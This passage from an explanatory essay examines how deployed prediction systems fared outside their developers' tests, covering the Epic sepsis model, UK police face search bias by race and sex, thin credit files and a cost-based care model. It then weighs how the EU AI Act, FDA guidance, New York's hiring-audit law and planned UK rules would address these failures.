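Randomisation makes the two groups of women alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways. Differences in disease frequency or equipment are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The result also holds whether or not the software uses shortcuts, because the trial measured the software's net effect on the screening of these women. Unlike the X-ray studies, which compared a model's scores in different places, the trial compared two ways of caring for the same population. It tested the whole procedure, including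 the radiologists, and did not measure how well the software would do alone.

Although the trial was randomised, its average effect depends on the mix of patients and may differ outside Sweden. A gain of 6.7 points could come from a gain of 10 points for 70% of cancers and a loss of one point for the other 30%. In a population with the reverse mix, the same software would gain only 2.3 points. The trial cannot rule out such differences, because it took place in one country with one AI system and did not record race or ethnicity. A screening programme with other mammography machines or a different population would need at least an external validation on its own images, with enough cancers in each group to detect a loss.

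## Systems in use, and the rules for testing them

Few models in use have been through a randomised trial like the Swedish one. Buyers usually have only the developer's test results, and outsiders find out how well the model works later, if at all. The records are unusually complete for two systems, a model that warns US hospitals of sepsis and a face search that UK police run against custody photographs.

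### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. Patients do best when treatment starts quickly, but sepsis is hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to follow, so it was opaque only because Epic kept the formula secret.

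Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. When Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, they got 0.63. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay. It flagged about 6,970 hospitalisations, of which 840 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,710 cases, about two-thirds of the total.

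Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores from after the onset. When they also counted scores from the three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, the record fills with blood tests and drug orders, and a model can score well by reacting to them. The collapsed-lung model had a similar advantage with patients who already had a drain. Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

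The model's performance also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher frequency of sepsis cannot lower the AUROC by itself, so the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. The three factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

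The researchers also suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Those hospitals would benefit only if the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it much better than it did at Michigan, because a smaller share of alerts are right where sepsis is rarer. With the sensitivity and specificity measured at Michigan (33% and 83%), about 13% of alerts would be right if 7% of patients had sepsis, and 6% if 3% did.

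The arrival of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks. In a second study, Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in spring 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of inpatients fell by 35%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and COVID-19 causes fever and organ failure. The count does not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, but it shows that the workload from a fixed threshold can change quickly. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

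Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled 22 external validations of five Epic prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the mean AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for the readmission model and 0.79 for the model of deterioration on the ward, the highest of the five. The means for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care were below the confidence intervals Epic had reported. The individual studies differed greatly in design and population, so a hospital cannot assume it would get the average result.

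Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. The second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, scores higher. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. It also reports large differences between institutions and many alerts, only a small share of which were correct.

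Results also depend on how researchers count the scores. Studies usually judge a sepsis model by each patient's highest score before onset, but staff see scores as they arrive and do not know which will be the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version per patient and per score, using 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per score. About one in seven flagged patients had sepsis, while about one in 25 high scores was a true positive. The 0.62 is not comparable with the old version's 0.63 from Michigan, which was measured per patient. Neither version's per-patient result shows how informative a single score is for the nurse who has to act on it.

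*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system. The model's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. A high AUROC is easier to reach in an emergency department than on a ward, because many emergency patients plainly do not have sepsis. The result still shows that some sepsis models stay accurate in a different setting.

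A model can help patients even if it is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a commercial model for children performed worse than its vendor had reported. But after two emergency departments introduced it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The death rate fell from 6% to 4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study compared periods before and after the change rather than assigning patients at random, so other changes in care could explain some of the improvement.

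### The UK police face search

UK police compare pictures of unknown people, often from CCTV or phones, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec's software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists the custody photographs that score above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. It adds that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check any possible match, and that a match is not evidence.

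The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). To measure false positives, it searched for volunteers who had no photograph in the database, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false match. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.8.

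| Person searched for | False positive rate | Expected false matches per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 52 |

The last column gives the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one wrong face. If 400 of 1,000 Black women searched for were not in the database, about 40 of those 400 searches would produce a false match. Searches for the other 600 could also list wrong faces beside the right one, but this rate does not count them. A false match puts at risk people in the database who look like the person in the CCTV picture, not that person.

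The gap between white and Black subjects is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the 3,914 searches, so their 0.04% rate is about one false match. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on only 60 people, and several pictures of one woman may well match the same wrong face. If each woman counts as one observation, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 20%.

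Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false positives, but the software missed more people who were in the database. It ranked the right photograph first, with a score above the threshold, for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. Compared with white subjects, Asian subjects had more false positives at 0.8 and more correct matches at 0.9, as if all their scores were a little too high. A stricter threshold for Asian faces alone might correct that. Black subjects had more false positives at 0.8 but fewer correct matches at 0.9, so the software was worse at telling their faces apart, and changing the threshold could only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

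According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500.

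Those figures count all possible matches, including false ones. In the laboratory's test, the 0.9 threshold lost only about 8% of correct matches. If the police had used a similar threshold on equally clear pictures, most of the 10,500 lost leads would have been false. But CCTV pictures are often blurred, and a blurred picture of the right person can score below a strict threshold, so the police may also have lost many correct matches. They could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that scored between the two thresholds and recording how many were correct. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

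The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a very strict threshold, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold loose enough to give false positives in 5% of searches, the only statistically significant differences were between age groups. The Cognitec software had large racial differences at a lower overall false positive rate, so the improvement is not due only to the choice of threshold.

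A perfect score on clear pictures of 401 people is limited evidence of accuracy on CCTV images. With no false positives in about 3,900 searches, the true rate could be as high as 0.08%. The national database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, and if each photograph adds the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.08% in the test would become about 8% in use. The second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the new algorithm, says officials will monitor its accuracy and fairness in use and can change the settings.

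The Home Office had planned to test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026, but police forces were still waiting for it at the end of the year. In November, the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could start to introduce it "from next year".

The same month, the police inspectorate for England and Wales published a review of these searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the review's main figures. UK police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If that figure covers the same kind of search as the earlier ones, police were using much looser settings than the strict threshold of 2024. The inspectors also found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and did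 too few other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Both findings weaken the argument that human checks make up for the software's bias, and without records nobody can count how many people police have wrongly investigated. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Neither record shows what caused the errors. The sepsis model may have lost accuracy at Michigan because of a different definition of sepsis, the timing of the scores, sicker patients or a reliance on clinicians' orders. To separate these causes, Epic or a hospital would have to score the same patients under both definitions, then again with the orders removed from their records. The face search may have been trained on too few images of Black women, or it may handle some lighting and skin tones badly. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report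 reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's later versions make fewer errors on the group with the most false matches. This suggests that the old software was at fault and the errors were avoidable, but it does not show whether the training data or the network was responsible, because a new version can change both.

### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved, such as minority and low-income borrowers. They traced most of the difference to "thin" credit files, which contain little information about whether people will repay because those people have had few loans. The design of the scoring model, including the ban on using race, mattered much less.

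A less precise score changes who gets a loan even when two groups are equally likely to repay. Suppose that in both groups the chance of repayment averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lender sees only a noisy signal of each applicant's chance, so its best estimate is

estimate = 80% + k × (signal − 80%)

Here k is the share of the signal's variance that reflects real differences between applicants. With thin files, k is low and the estimates stay close to the average. The table assumes normal distributions and a lender that approves anyone with an estimate of at least 85%.

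| | Thick files (k = 0.8) | Thin files (k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 8.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Applicants approved | 29% | 18% |
| Approved among those whose true chance is at least 85% | 76% | 37% |

The lender applies the same rule to both groups and its estimates are calibrated in each, but good applicants with thin files are only half as likely to get a loan as those with thick ones. If the lender instead approved anyone with an estimate above 75%, it would approve 82% of applicants with thin files and only 71% of those with thick ones, because the noise would then hide bad risks as well as good ones. Thin files therefore reduce approval rates most where lenders are selective.

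This is noise in the sense used by Chen and colleagues, so adding more people with thin files to the training data would not remove it, and neither would Group DRO or a more complex model. Lenders would need new information about each applicant, such as a record of rent payments. They could also lend to more people with thin files to learn who repays, since they never find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Refusing an applicant also keeps that person's file thin, which makes their next application harder to judge.

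Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise credit scores would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. The estimate comes from an economic model of how lenders behave, not an experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

### A model that predicted the wrong outcome

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a different fault in a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care.

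Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would understate the needs of patients who receive less care than they need. Suppose two patients each need $8,000 of care next year, but the second lives far from a clinic and will receive only $6,000 of it. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the second patient as less in need.

At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model did not use race as an input, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. A tester who also measured cost would have found nothing wrong in an external validation.

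Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients and inputs to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the outcome changed, this is much better evidence of a cause than the sepsis record or the face search. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped, because their records would have contained the same gap between cost and need. Epic's reliance on billing codes was a milder form of the same problem.

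### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, policing, hiring and medical devices. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most uses, including credit and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover British police or American hospitals, but their failures can help test what its articles would achieve.

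Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. This would have given Epic a reason to test its model at hospitals with very sick patients. It might not have helped the face search, because if 2% of a country's people are Black women, a representative training set is also 2% Black women, which may be too few. The theory of small groups suggests that developers should often include more than a proportionate share. Representative data also would not add information to a thin credit file.

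The same article requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A developer who had to write down that cost was being used as a measure of medical need might have noticed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. This is the only provision discussed here that clearly addresses a badly chosen outcome.

Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum. Epic's fact sheet stated an accuracy, but the figure was of little use at Michigan. The police had the error rates by group when they went back to the looser threshold. Instructions therefore help most when the buyer can compare them with a local test and is willing to act on the result.

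In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends that developers report results separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and race, with confidence intervals. The guidance is not binding and applies only to products that the FDA reviews. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before the agency first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, in April 2024. Results by group would show a gap like the one in the chest X-ray studies, as long as the labels were right. If the developer had counted sepsis from billing codes, every group's results would have contained the same mistake. The care-management model probably falls outside the guidance, because it allocated places in a programme and did not diagnose or treat anyone.

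New York City's rule on hiring software, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have had an independent audit within the past year and must publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

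Results for combinations of sex and race are valuable because separate results for each would have understated the face search's errors for Black women. But the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate.

A percentage limit is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to measure, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 is 1.9% of the data and falls under the limit, even though a selection rate of 20% could be estimated to within about two percentage points. In an audit of 500 applicants, a group of 15 is 3% of the data and must be included. If the software selected three of them, the interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 45%. A minimum number of people, or a duty to publish intervals, would work better.

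Selection rates also don't measure accuracy. In the credit example, the ratio for applicants with thin files would be 0.63 with the strict cut-off, which an auditor would notice. With the looser cut-off, they would have the higher selection rate and would appear to have the advantage, even though the lender still judged them less accurately. An audit of the care-management model would have been even more misleading. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in that study but 17.7% of those selected, so the model would have appeared to favour them.

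The rule has also produced few audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. A missing audit leaves applicants with no results to look at, but it does not prove a violation, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the law.

Britain is planning a facial recognition law that, according to the Home Office, will require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and will let a new watchdog seek a court order to stop a police force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

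The Home Office had already commissioned an independent test that found the bias, so a duty to test would not have prevented what happened in 2024. The rules lacked a duty to publish the result and act on it. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before the public did, and complained about this in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It has since audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, some about checking accuracy and bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

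The new watchdog could require forces to act on a bad result if it has the powers and the staff. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but notes that the government has not said who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable. Such a decision was needed in 2024, when forces had to choose between more leads and fewer false matches. On 17 November 2026, the commissioner was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament.
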